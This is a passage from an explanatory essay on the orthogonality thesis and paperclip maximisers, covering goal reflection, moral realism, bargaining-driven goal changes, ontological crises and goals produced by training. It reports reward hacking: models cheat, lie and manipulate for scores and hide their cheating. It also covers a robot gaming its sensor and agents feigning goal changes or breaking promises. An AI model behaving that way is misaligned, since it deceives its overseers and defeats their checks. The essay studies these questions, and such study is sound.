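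Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the case. Its defenders could assume that no goal is better than any other, so the machine would discover nothing by reflecting on its goal, but Müller and Cannon say that nobody has stated and justified this assumption. Or defenders could say that the machine would have moral insight but no motivation to act on it, which would also need an argument. Müller and Cannon conclude that no sound argument of this kind exists yet, though they accept that a purely instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

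They therefore don't deny that a paperclip maximiser with instrumental intelligence is possible. They object to one with general intelligence, but their argument shows at most that such an agent could examine its goal, not that it would then change it.

### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Häggström answers by going through four possibilities that Müller and Cannon list. A superintelligent machine might be unable to reflect on its goals, might be able to but never do it, might reflect but never revise its goals, or might revise them but not act on the new ones.

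Häggström argues that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would be able to reflect on its goal, because a superintelligence can by definition do any thinking that humans can. He also argues that it could not revise its goal and then ignore the new one, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He thinks it would reflect constantly on its instrumental goals, since finding good ones is much of what intelligence is for. He thinks it would probably also reflect on its final goal at times, as people do when they think about their lives as a whole, but he regards this question as open and says the answer may depend on the machine's design.

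Häggström claims that reflection would rarely or never change a paperclip maximiser's final goal, except in special situations that involve other agents. If something prompted the agent to wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it would still judge "better" by the number of paperclips, so it would usually keep its goal.

He then argues that the Go program could consider any of the thoughts that are supposedly inaccessible to it, though it might not be able to conclude that they are true. The more intelligent someone is, for example, the harder it should be for them to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Müller and Cannon's list includes the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. If "utility" means games of Go won, and the number of wins stays the same, killing everyone has exactly zero utility and the thought is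 false. If it means something independent of the program's goal, such as the balance of pleasure over suffering, the program may well agree that the thought is true, but its goal is to win at Go, so it has no reason to care.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Dung points out that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. Müller and Cannon are right that it would be arbitrary to let a machine think about electricity and not about promises, but the thesis doesn't require any such limit. A paperclip maximiser that wanted to predict human resistance would need to know a great deal about suffering, rights and promises.

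Häggström also thinks that all intelligence is instrumental, since he can hardly name an aspect of it that would not serve some goal. He attributes people's willingness to change their life goals to confusion rather than superior intelligence. In his view, we don't know clearly what our final goals are, so we try out different ones until something suits us. He thinks a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose is one of the closest human approximations to a paperclip maximiser's dedication.

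Confusion can't be the whole explanation, because people sometimes change their values knowingly. Bostrom mentions someone who doesn't particularly like children now but decides to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake. He suggests that this person may already value becoming someone who cares like that, or may want the experience of being a parent. If so, they are still choosing according to their present values. People also have many goals, and Müller and Cannon note that we often reflect on one because it conflicts with another. Someone who loves both mountaineering and their family can use one to criticise the other. A paperclip maximiser has no second final goal with which to criticise its first, so the fact that people revise their goals is better evidence about agents with many goals than about paperclip maximisers.

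The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser, being so clever, couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal was never to maximise paperclips. Its goal must have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal, and then pursuing that. He later admits that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a highly intelligent agent can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which is part of what he is trying to defend.

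### Whether moral truth would change its mind

The assumption would be false if recognising moral truths motivated intelligent agents strongly enough to change what they pursue. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. If it is correct, the argument goes, a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is worth pursuing, see that paperclips are not, and pursue something better.

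The argument assumes that there are truths about what is worth pursuing, that a sufficiently intelligent agent would find them, and that knowing them would move the agent to act on them. The last assumption is known as moral internalism. Häggström calls the combination of these assumptions the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but doesn't think anyone can give it a probability of zero.

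A realist can support the first premise by pointing to mathematics. Numbers are not physical objects, yet we expect a superintelligence to know more about them than we do, so perhaps it would also know more about value. But a paperclip maximiser that gets its arithmetic wrong will make fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to correct the mistake. A mistake about the value of pleasure need not reduce its output, as long as it knows what people believe about pleasure and how they will behave. It might still discover the moral truth using reasoning skills it developed for other purposes.

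The second premise is more doubtful. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held that beliefs cannot motivate action without a desire. Believing that aspirin relieves headaches leads someone to take it only if they want relief. On this view, a paperclip maximiser that came to believe paperclips are worthless would keep making them, because it has no desire to do something worthwhile.

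Philosophers dispute Hume's theory, but Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, he argues, an agent could have a standing desire strong enough to override them. A highly intelligent agent might also never acquire those beliefs, or its mind might be so alien that it has nothing quite like our beliefs and desires. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over mild discomfort on any other day. This man may be irrational, but he could still be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

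Dung argues that the machine could keep its goal even if a strong form of internalism were true. His example is amoralists, people who understand morality very well, perhaps as professors of ethics, but feel no motivation to follow it. Internalists usually accept that such people can exist, but say that they don't sincerely judge that they ought to do anything and that they use moral words without fully meaning them. So internalism would not rule out a superintelligence that said killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. It would only imply that the machine had not made a genuine moral judgement.

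A realist could reply that a machine incapable of genuine moral judgement lacks an ability that humans have, and so falls short of superintelligence. That may be a fair use of the word, but the machine would be just as good at science, strategy and making paperclips. To rule it out, the realist would have to show that these abilities depend on moral motivation. The philosopher Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses, comes closest to this. He points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths and suggests that minds learn to respond to moral and other features together, so that removing one ability would damage the other. As Dung notes, Railton doesn't claim that this is the only way to build a superintelligence. If Railton is right, highly intelligent paperclip maximisers are unlikely but still possible.

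Surveys suggest that the premises of the realist argument have substantial support among philosophers but are far from settled. According to Dung, about 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned towards moral realism in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the same people answered both questions, between about 7% and 41% could hold both views. Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the true share may be towards the lower end.

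The realist argument is the most ambitious objection based on reflection, because it concerns whether highly intelligent paperclip maximisers are possible at all. If every sufficiently intelligent mind must know the moral truth and act on it, no such mind can be a paperclip maximiser, however carefully someone builds it. Even then, the goal that replaces paperclips need not be humane or varied. Häggström cites Bostrom's example of a world where morality requires maximising pleasure. A superintelligence there might convert as much matter as it could, including us, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second.

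Häggström also describes a middle position, which he takes from Armstrong. An agent might keep changing its goal as it reflects until it settles on one. It could settle on almost any goal if orthogonality is right, but on only one if the Tall Order is right. On the middle position, it could settle on any of a limited number of goals, and making paperclips might not be among them. A paperclip maximiser would then be possible but unstable. Häggström gives no evidence for this position, and anyone who holds it has to explain why the agent would change its goal, given that it judges each change by the goal it has at the time.

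### When changing the goal makes more paperclips

A paperclip maximiser won't always preserve its goal, because sometimes it will get more paperclips if it stops wanting them. Bostrom lists several reasons why an agent might change its final goal on purpose. The ones that matter here involve other agents that can tell what it wants. An agent might also want to have a certain sort of goal, as a person might want to become compassionate, or it might discard a rarely used part of its utility function to save storage space. These two reasons have little force for Clippy, whose goal is short and concerns only paperclips. Clippy may also have to restate its goal when it learns new physics, but that is a different problem.

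Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, kidnaps a paperclip maximiser and reads its goal in its source code. The kidnapper orders the maximiser to adopt ecosystem preservation as its own goal. If the maximiser refuses, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the maximiser obeys, the kidnapper will create and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Sweden's highest mountain, Kebnekaise. Pretending to obey won't work, because the kidnapper can read the code. The maximiser works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

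But the captive has to be almost certain it can't escape. A paperclip weighs about a gram, and the Earth contains roughly 2 × 10²⁷ grams of iron. For an agent whose utility is linear in paperclips, a one in 20 billion chance of escaping and using all that iron is worth as much as the heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. An agent with the bounded utility function n/(n + 1,000,000) would give in far more readily, because the heap already brings its utility extremely close to the maximum.

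The outcome also depends on how the agent makes decisions. Häggström says that the captive gives in under both classical theories: causal decision theory, which recommends the action with the best effects, and evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news. The captive seems not to give in under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial approach partly designed to resist blackmail. Roughly, an agent following this theory considers what would happen if its way of deciding always gave a certain answer, including when other agents predict it. If the kidnapper can see in the code that its captive would never give in, it has less reason to make a threat, because it would gain nothing.

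Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, describe many less violent cases. They give three conditions that probably hold in most of them: the agent expects that changing its goal will serve the old one better, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe what it wants. Without the last condition, the agent could keep its goal and pretend to have changed it.

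One of their cases concerns promises. Suppose Alice can supply steel worth 1,000 paperclips, and the agent promises to pay her afterwards, at a cost of 100 paperclips. Once it has the steel, it can pay her and end up with 900 paperclips, or cheat and end up with 1,000. It would cheat, so Alice keeps her steel and the agent gets nothing. If it visibly rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise counts as a loss of 200 paperclips, cheating is worth only 800 to it and paying is worth 900. Alice can now trust it, and it ends up with 900 paperclips instead of none. A good reputation could sometimes earn the same trust, but reputation matters less for an agent that can cheat and later rewrite itself to be honest.

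The agent could also give itself a strong aversion to giving in to blackmail, so that nobody bothers to threaten it. In bargaining over 100 dollars, an agent that visibly couldn't bear to receive less than 80 would probably get 80, although two such agents bargaining with each other would get nothing. If a paperclip maximiser expected to meet enemies who would want to hurt it, it could even make itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to spite it, and those would count towards its original goal.

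An agent that rewrites its own goal may end up working against the original one. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance and rewrite themselves to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because, by their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks from cooperation could outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to eliminate paperclips, although it approved of each change when it made it. It could have protected its original goal by first adding a rule that any later change must also be good for paperclips. It could also have hidden a program to restore that goal later, but after the change it would no longer want the old goal back, so it would search its own code for such a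 program.

Miller and colleagues present these cases as counterexamples to strong orthogonality, which they define as the claim that nearly any goal can go with nearly any level of intelligence in *every* environment. Yudkowsky's strong form is a different claim, that wanting paperclips brings no special difficulty. The cases don't refute it, because an agent with a kinder goal would face the same threats and bargains. They also don't show that paperclip maximisers are impossible, since each case starts with a working one. The cases show that the stability of an agent's goal depends partly on its surroundings. An agent far more powerful than any other doesn't need to win anyone's trust and would keep its goal.

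An agent with many equal rivals could face severe pressure to change its goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, a January 2020 draft by Miller and colleagues, considers agents that compete for scarce resources with the same technology and die if they fall slightly behind. Each divides its utility function between influencing other agents and everything else it cares about. If a larger share for influence brings in more resources, any agent that keeps that share small will die, and the survivors will devote almost all of their utility functions to influence. They might converge on nearly the same utility function. A former paperclip maximiser would probably still give paperclips a small weight, because it would have allowed only changes that it expected to produce more of them. The agents could avoid most of this by agreeing to limit how far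 they change their goals, but each would be tempted to break the agreement where only one neighbour could see.

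## A paperclip maximiser that learns new physics

A paperclip maximiser with no rivals has no reason to bargain its goal away, but it could still lose track of what the goal means. "Paperclip" is a word for an everyday object, while fundamental physics describes the world in terms of particles and fields. As the agent improves its theory of the world, it may adopt one that no longer contains paperclips.

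An agent's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) introduced the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when an agent replaces its ontology and its goal does not apply to the new one. He imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, where atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, and its new model may not mention them at all.

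### Bent wire in a world of fields

Suppose the workshop machine's first model of the world is a list of solid objects, each with a material, a size and a shape. The machine counts every piece of steel wire bent like a paperclip. Then it learns that wire consists of atoms, and that atoms are patterns in fields that extend through all of space. Its new model gives the state of the fields at every point. Nothing in the model is labelled "wire", and there is no exact boundary between the wire and the air.

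The machine could carry its count over to the new physics in at least three ways. It could count patterns that amount to steel clips of the usual size. It could count anything with the shape of a paperclip, however small. Or it could count simulated clips as well, meaning patterns inside a computer that bend and grip simulated paper as a clip would. The assumed sizes in the table are 1,000 atoms for the smallest clip shape and a million atoms of computer hardware for a simulated clip. A gram of iron or computer hardware contains roughly 10²² atoms.

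| What counts | Clips per gram | What the machine would build |
|---|---|---|
| Steel clips of the usual size | 1 | Mines and steelworks |
| Clip shapes of any size | 10¹⁹ | Factories that assemble atoms |
| Simulated clips | 10¹⁶ | Computers and power stations |

All three rules give the same total for the clips the machine has made so far, so its past work can't show which rule is right, but they differ enormously about the future. A planet covered in microscopic clips contains no paperclips under the first rule, while one covered in ordinary clips wastes nearly all of its material under the second. The third rule also requires the machine to supply energy for as long as it wants the clips to last, whereas a steel clip lasts without any. From a distance, a machine that followed the third rule might look much like an intelligence maximiser.

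The usual argument for goal preservation doesn't help the machine choose. When it considered switching to thumbtacks, it could compare how many paperclips each choice would produce. Here it must choose between ways of counting paperclips, and its old utility function gives no number for a world described as fields. It also can't pick whichever rule gives the highest total, since that would be like altering its counter.

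The machine might crash before it can choose how to translate its goal. Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) describes a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. A prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with one based on particle physics. The robot's utility function accepts only a list of objects with shapes and colours, so it returns an error and the robot crashes. One commenter on Dai's post thought the problem was that there were too many solutions, since a great many translations of the goal would still have the robot collect change in its original surroundings.

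### Caring only about the old physics

An agent could also keep running but ignore the world it has discovered. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asked how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. He chose diamond because physics seems to define it precisely, as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. If this goal is hard to specify, a goal about paperclips should be harder to specify.

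*Ontology identification* considers one attempt at designing a diamond maximiser, a variant of AIXI whose hypotheses are all universes built from classical atoms. Real experiments reveal nuclei and quantum effects, which no simple universe of this kind would produce. The agent therefore concludes that it lives in an atomic universe containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. It then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the computer. Its behaviour is hard to predict, but it probably wouldn't fill our universe with diamonds.

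An agent that accepts quantum physics can behave just as oddly if its utility function gives the same value to every quantum world, because its decisions then depend entirely on theories it has almost abandoned. Suppose it is 99.9999% sure that the world consists of fields, where its utility is always zero, and gives the remaining 0.0001% to a world where solid wire is fundamental. A plan that makes a billion clips if the world consists of fields, and none otherwise, has an expected utility of zero. A plan that makes a single clip in the world of solid wire has an expected utility of 0.000001, so the agent prefers it.

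### De Blanc's method of translation

De Blanc proposed to translate the utility function automatically. His method looks for a map, φ, from states of the new model to states of the old one. The map can be uncertain, so a new state may correspond to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3. The new utility of a state s is then

U_new(s) = Σ φ(old state | s) × U_old(old state), summed over the old states

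To find φ, De Blanc searched for it together with a second map in the other direction, so that each model could stand in for the other as well as possible. An agent should be able to translate its new state into the old model, predict there what an action will do, translate the result back, and get nearly what the new model predicts. The two models should also give similar predictions of what the agent will observe. De Blanc measured the remaining disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and used a program to search for the maps that minimised it.

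He tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares and wants to stand on the rightmost one. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that there are five squares. The best result from ten runs of the program matched the ends of the two corridors and split the new middle square almost evenly between the old second and third squares. The new right-hand square therefore gets a utility of 1 and the others get 0, as most people would expect.

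The translation is less accurate in the middle. If the agent steps right from the second square of the new corridor, it arrives at the third. If it predicts the same step through the old model, it gets a 28% chance of the third square and a 72% chance of the fourth. The error doesn't affect its goal, because it can see when it has reached the right-hand end. If it had wanted to stand on the old third square, the new fourth square would have been worth 1 and the new middle square about 0.5, which is less obviously correct.

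In the workshop, de Blanc's method would probably favour ordinary steel clips. A heap of microscopic clips looks and behaves like powder, so the map would match it to powder in the old model, and powder contains no paperclips. Likewise, a computer running simulated clips would map to just a computer. But this depends on matching the models by their predictions. Colthurst (2013) suggested other standards, such as preferring utility functions that are symmetrical or that short, fast programs can compute. He thought a robot's designer was responsible for giving it good standards as well as a good initial goal.

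De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and it takes too much computing power for large ones. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors never change. His program found several solutions that no small adjustment could improve, so the agent might settle on a poor translation even with the standard fixed.

### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

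Jessica Taylor thinks difficulties like these count against strong orthogonality. She contrasts strong orthogonality with what she calls the diagonality thesis, the view that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases.

Taylor's obliqueness thesis is that both are false. She argues that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values, but not so much that all agents end up with the same ones. For example, two paperclip maximisers that became vastly more intelligent might both stop wanting ordinary paperclips but still want different things. She also denies that agents generally divide into beliefs that improve with thought and values that don't change. Her rough guess is that values and intelligence are only "3 degrees off" from diagonal, though she says it is unclear what question this number is an answer to.

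Obliqueness is easier to defend than convergence because it requires only that intelligence has some influence on values. This also makes it less informative, since it would cover both a paperclip maximiser that came to prefer slightly smaller clips and one that gave up clips for music.

### Limited reasoners

One of Taylor's arguments starts from bounded rationality, which is reasoning with limited time and computing power. No agent in a complicated world can calculate expected utility exactly. Agents of low intelligence tend to have inconsistent preferences, which can leave them worse off. Suppose an agent will pay a penny to swap a brass clip for a steel one, another to swap steel for copper, and a third to swap copper for brass. It can end up with the clip it started with and three pennies fewer. Intelligent agents should therefore have more consistent preferences, so intelligence and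 values are not independent. Taylor thinks this contradicts strong orthogonality and casts some doubt on the weak form, since very inconsistent values would limit how intelligent an agent could be.

The argument is convincing about consistency, but it doesn't count against the goal of maximising paperclips, because that goal is consistent. It is a better objection to a superintelligence with chaotic values. It could also matter for an agent that starts with inconsistent urges about wire, because such an agent could make its preferences consistent in several ways, and only some of them would make it a paperclip maximiser.

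Taylor's next argument uses logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a betting market in which a growing collection of programs bets on the statements, a theorem prover settles the bets it can, and the prices serve as probabilities. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, but Taylor regards it as one of the best theoretical models of a limited reasoner.

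Some statements can never be proved or refuted from a given set of axioms. The algorithm's probability for such a statement can settle at many different values, so more thought need not bring all reasoners to the same view, which counts against diagonality. But these probabilities also shift as the algorithm makes them consistent with its other beliefs, and it is hard to know in advance which statements are undecidable. If an agent treated "utility" as one more term in its mathematical theory, its judgements of utility would shift too. Taylor concludes that it is hard to find any part of such a reasoner that further thought does not change.

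Whether this applies to a paperclip maximiser depends on how its builders specify the goal. Suppose they define utility as the output of a program that takes a complete description of a world, counts the paperclips and always finishes. The agent may revise its estimate of that output many times, but the output is fixed. Similarly, someone might guess that there are 40 million primes below a billion and later revise this to 51 million, but they are still estimating the same number. If the builders instead supply a few examples of paperclips and leave the agent to work out the rest, nothing determines whether a microscopic clip counts, so further thought could change the goal. The argument therefore supports obliqueness for loosely specified goals, which may well be more common.

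Taylor adds that when designers try to keep beliefs and goals apart in a machine with enough computing power, some process inside it may develop aims of its own and take over, which was also one of Christiano's worries. She also points out that human brains don't divide neatly into beliefs and values, though she accepts that this doesn't settle the matter for superintelligences. (A further argument, that beliefs and values can trade places in an explanation of behaviour, bears on what an observer could learn about an agent's goal.)

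However, a paperclip maximiser doesn't need a goal that its builders could cleanly remove. *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes being able to design a system for any goal from being able to design one that can switch between arbitrary goals while it runs. A paperclip maximiser requires only the first. Its desire for paperclips could be hard to separate from everything it knows about metal and still be its only final goal.

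### Better theories and greater symmetry

Taylor's argument from ontological change bears most directly on new physics. More intelligent agents tend to adopt more realistic ontologies, and utility functions are most naturally stated in terms of an ontology, so intelligence affects values through the agent's picture of the world. She knows of no satisfactory way to carry old values over to a new ontology. It would be easy if new theories agreed with old ones and only added detail, but physics has not developed that way. Relativity, for example, does more than fill gaps in Newton's theory. Any translation therefore has to distort something, like lining up two floor plans that connect the rooms differently. An agent could try to minimise the distortion, but Taylor thinks that choosing how to measure it is more a matter of preference than of rationality.

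She is right that the translation isn't purely a question of fact, as the three ways of counting clips show, but some translations may still be better than others. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that, by default, if something an agent values turns out to consist of parts, the agent should value those parts in that arrangement. Someone who valued warmth for its own sake could learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles and go on valuing it. By this default, the paperclips on the bench are still paperclips, whatever they consist of.

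The default works less well when one concept turns out to cover two things. If people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and fireplaces as a single quality, they would have to decide what to do when they learned that the two are physically unrelated. Arbital accepts that an agent could consistently resolve this confusion by no longer caring about warmth. So consistency alone doesn't guarantee that a paperclip maximiser will still want paperclips after resolving a similar confusion.

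Wei Dai replied to Taylor that the lack of a good solution so far is very weak evidence that none exists. Taylor says she would change her mind about this argument if somebody found a good solution. For now, the argument rests partly on the fact that a hard problem remains open.

Taylor also thinks paperclips are most natural as a goal at around human intelligence, and become less natural as an agent's ontology improves. A goal that reuses concepts the agent already needs takes fewer bits to describe. Suppose a mathematical goal saves 20 bits and a paperclip goal saves none. If each extra bit halves an agent's probability, as in AIXI's weighting of programs, the agent with the mathematical goal is about a million times as likely. This would be a serious objection to strong orthogonality, which Taylor interprets as the claim that an agent's description is about as long as separate descriptions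 of its intelligence and its goal. But real agents don't come from random programs, and 20 bits would be trivial for a mind that stores trillions. The calculation also concerns only which agents are likely, so it doesn't show that a paperclip maximiser would work less well.

In her argument from symmetry, Taylor says that people who think harder about values tend to treat similar cases more alike. For example, people who have thought at length about personal identity are more likely to accept that having the same atoms doesn't matter, because a perfect copy has the same arrangement. She expects a superintelligence to notice many more symmetries and adjust its values to fit them. It might decide that if a steel paperclip counts, a copper one of the same shape should too, and perhaps a simulated one.

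This may be a fact about people more than about intelligence. People start with many conflicting intuitions, and those who enjoy abstract consistency may spend longest on such questions. A stamp collector can know that a forgery looks identical to the original and still want only the original. Noticing a symmetry changes an agent's goal only if the agent already cares about symmetry or its goal doesn't clearly cover the case. Colthurst therefore treated symmetry as something the designer has to supply.

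### Defining the target once

An agent might avoid the problem by fixing its definition of "paperclip" at the start and never updating it. A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that preferences about things in a person's mental map already refer to the real world, because the world determines the map. The agent can therefore keep its old process for turning the world into a list of objects and its old rule for counting the clips in that list, and use quantum physics to predict the count they would produce. Similarly, another commenter observed that learning that apples are made of atoms had not made it harder for him to eat them.

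*Ontology identification* describes a related approach, in which the agent keeps a program that searches its model for the target. For diamond, the program might look for a structure with six of one kind of part and six of another, joined to four similar structures in a tetrahedron. After each change of theory, the agent runs the same program on the new model. But the program has to recognise the target in models that its builders never saw. It could also accept some pattern that is easy to produce, like the earlier image-recognition program, and the agent would then have a stable but strange goal.

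The agent could ask its programmers about doubtful cases, but it would first have to find "programmers" in its new ontology, which raises the same problem. Taylor similarly argues that people who accepted Yudkowsky's alien offer and worked for the aliens' money would eventually have to decide what the aliens count as a paperclip, and that their answer would depend on how much they had thought about it. These people could ask the aliens, but Clippy has no employer to ask.

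*The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) presents a stronger objection than Taylor's. It argues that humans survive radical changes in their worldview because their values are loose and their minds contain many competing perspectives that can merge. If this is the only way to survive such changes, any mind able to do pioneering science must be open to changes in its values. A mind rigid enough to keep wanting paperclips would be too rigid to make the discoveries it needed to take over the universe. But the human case shows only that loose values are one way to survive such changes. Another would be for an agent to revise its physics freely while keeping a separate definition of paperclips, and nobody has shown that this separation would make it bad at physics.

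Even if the definition changes, the goal can still be narrow. A diamond maximiser that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier, counts as carbon. Whatever it decides, it still values only diamonds. Similarly, the choice between steel, microscopic and simulated clips has enormous consequences, because a maximiser will produce whichever accepted version takes the fewest resources to make, but all three machines value a single kind of thing. Taylor's arguments therefore give little support to the hope that Clippy will develop many goals.

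### How much of orthogonality survives

The weak form of the orthogonality thesis is almost unaffected, because it requires only one possible agent, and that agent's builders could already have the correct physics and state the goal in its terms. Each of the three rules would then describe a definite goal that an agent could pursue. The remaining gap is practical, since nobody has written a rule that would find paperclips in any model a general learner might invent. The weak form would be seriously threatened only if no accurate theory allowed a rule for identifying paperclips. People who know quantum physics can still count paperclips easily, which suggests that such a rule is possible.

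This problem counts more against strong orthogonality, because an agent that keeps learning has to keep working out what its goal refers to, which is a difficulty beyond finding policies that lead to many paperclips. De Blanc noted that an agent whose utility depends only on its own sensory data avoids this difficulty, because its possible observations stay the same when its theory changes. Goals about the outside world are therefore harder to preserve than some others, and the strictest version of strong orthogonality is probably false.

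However, Yudkowsky's test was whether a paperclip maximiser would face difficulties that a kinder agent would not, and here the kinder agent seems to face greater ones. "Person" and "pain" are not basic terms in physics either, and they are much harder to define than bent wire. *Ontology identification* compares the carbon-14 question to asking how much chimpanzees matter, once we know that they have many but not all of the parts of a human mind. If changes of ontology erode goals, they should erode human values at least as much as the goal of making paperclips.

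The possibility of learning new physics mostly weakens the claim that a paperclip maximiser would be stable. An agent with a loosely specified goal might revise its physics several times and end up making something its builders would not recognise. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that strange minds are possible, but denies that we should expect a self-improving one to stay bound to a "semantically thin" goal it picked up in training. The effort of maintaining such a goal could also put the agent at a disadvantage against rivals. A carefully specified goal is more likely to last, but its builders would first have to solve the problem Yudkowsky posed about maximising diamonds, which was unsolved at the time.

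## A system whose goals come from training

Yudkowsky's diamond problem arises when builders write a goal down. The developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, don't write a utility function. They start with a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, and adjust the numbers until the network is good at predicting the next word of human-written text. Then they use reinforcement learning. The network attempts tasks, a person or a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure changes the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Any goals the system ends up with are by-products of these adjustments. The question here is how likely this process is to produce a paperclip maximiser.

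### What a reward leaves open

Suppose a workshop trains a robot by giving it a point for every paperclip that drops into a tray with a sensor. After a year, the robot fills the tray quickly. It may want paperclips or a high reading on the sensor, or it may have no goal, only a habit of bending any wire in front of it. All three robots would earn the same points, so the workshop can't tell from the points which one it has trained. They would behave differently only if something changed. If the workshop ran out of wire, a robot that wanted paperclips would look for more, a robot that wanted a high reading might drop gravel on the sensor, and a robot with only the habit would stand still.

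In 2022, researchers demonstrated this problem in CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end, still dodging obstacles skilfully. The reward had been correct throughout training, but the agents had learned to pursue something that only coincided with it. This is a small example of inner alignment failure, which is also what goes wrong in Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip story.

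A more recent concern is about systems that pursue the reward itself. Christiano, who helped invent one of the main methods of training language models on human feedback, discussed this in his 2026 Hinton Lectures. According to podcast host Rob Wiblin's summary, he thinks current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

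In the workshop, all the robots earned equal points because the sensor never made a mistake. But suppose 20 of 1,000 training tasks have faulty tests that no honest solution can pass. A model that does what the developers intended passes at most 980 tasks, while one that looks for whatever the tests accept could pass all 1,000. Training would then favour the second model's behaviour, but that doesn't show that a high score becomes the model's final goal.

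### From possible to likely

None of this follows from the orthogonality thesis. Critics often complain that people defend the possibility of a paperclip maximiser and then argue as if they had shown that it is likely. The name of the thesis may encourage this, because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated" and conclude that a machine's intelligence gives no information about its goals. If humane goals are also a tiny fraction of all possible goals, a disastrous AI seems almost certain.

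The last step treats training as a random draw. If a jar contains a million balls and ten are white, someone who draws blindly has a one in 100,000 chance of getting a white one, but someone who can look for a white ball has a much better chance. Similarly, developers want systems that people can live with, they train them on human writing, and they can discard those that behave badly. They might also find it easier to sell limited services than general agents that pursue their own goals. Any of these factors could produce a strong correlation between intelligence and tolerable goals, even if every other combination is possible.

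Defenders of the thesis can reply that the possibility of a paperclip maximiser is enough to answer people who think a sufficiently intelligent machine would automatically be good. The case for danger then depends on other arguments, such as the one about faulty tests. This reply is fair, but anyone who thinks a paperclip maximiser is likely still needs evidence about training. People who think it is unlikely need such evidence too, because showing that an argument for a claim is invalid does not show that the claim is false.

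The complaint is a stronger objection to paperclip maximisers than to misaligned AI in general, because a huge variety of goals would differ from what developers intended, and only a small part of them are single goals about one kind of object.

### Preferences in short answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have anything like a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then repeatedly asked 23 models to choose between pairs of these outcomes, swapping the order of the options in case a model favoured whichever came first.

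They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the answers. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much the model's valuation of it wavers. The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For example, if the average utilities are 3 and 2 and both variances are 0.5, the expression in brackets equals 1, and the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

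Utilities of this kind fitted the answers of larger models better. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, and in the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular. Larger models came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, as an expected utility maximiser would. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

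This is evidence that the preferences aren't just noise, but consistent preferences can cover many different things. The models' utilities also had a different shape from Clippy's. When Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantity N of a good, a curve of the form

U(N) = a ln N + b

often fitted the answers very well. On this curve, going from 10 units to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. For Clippy, whose utility is linear, going from 100 to 1,000 is worth ten times as much. An agent with logarithmic utilities for several goods usually has reason to spread its efforts among them, because each extra unit of a plentiful good adds little.

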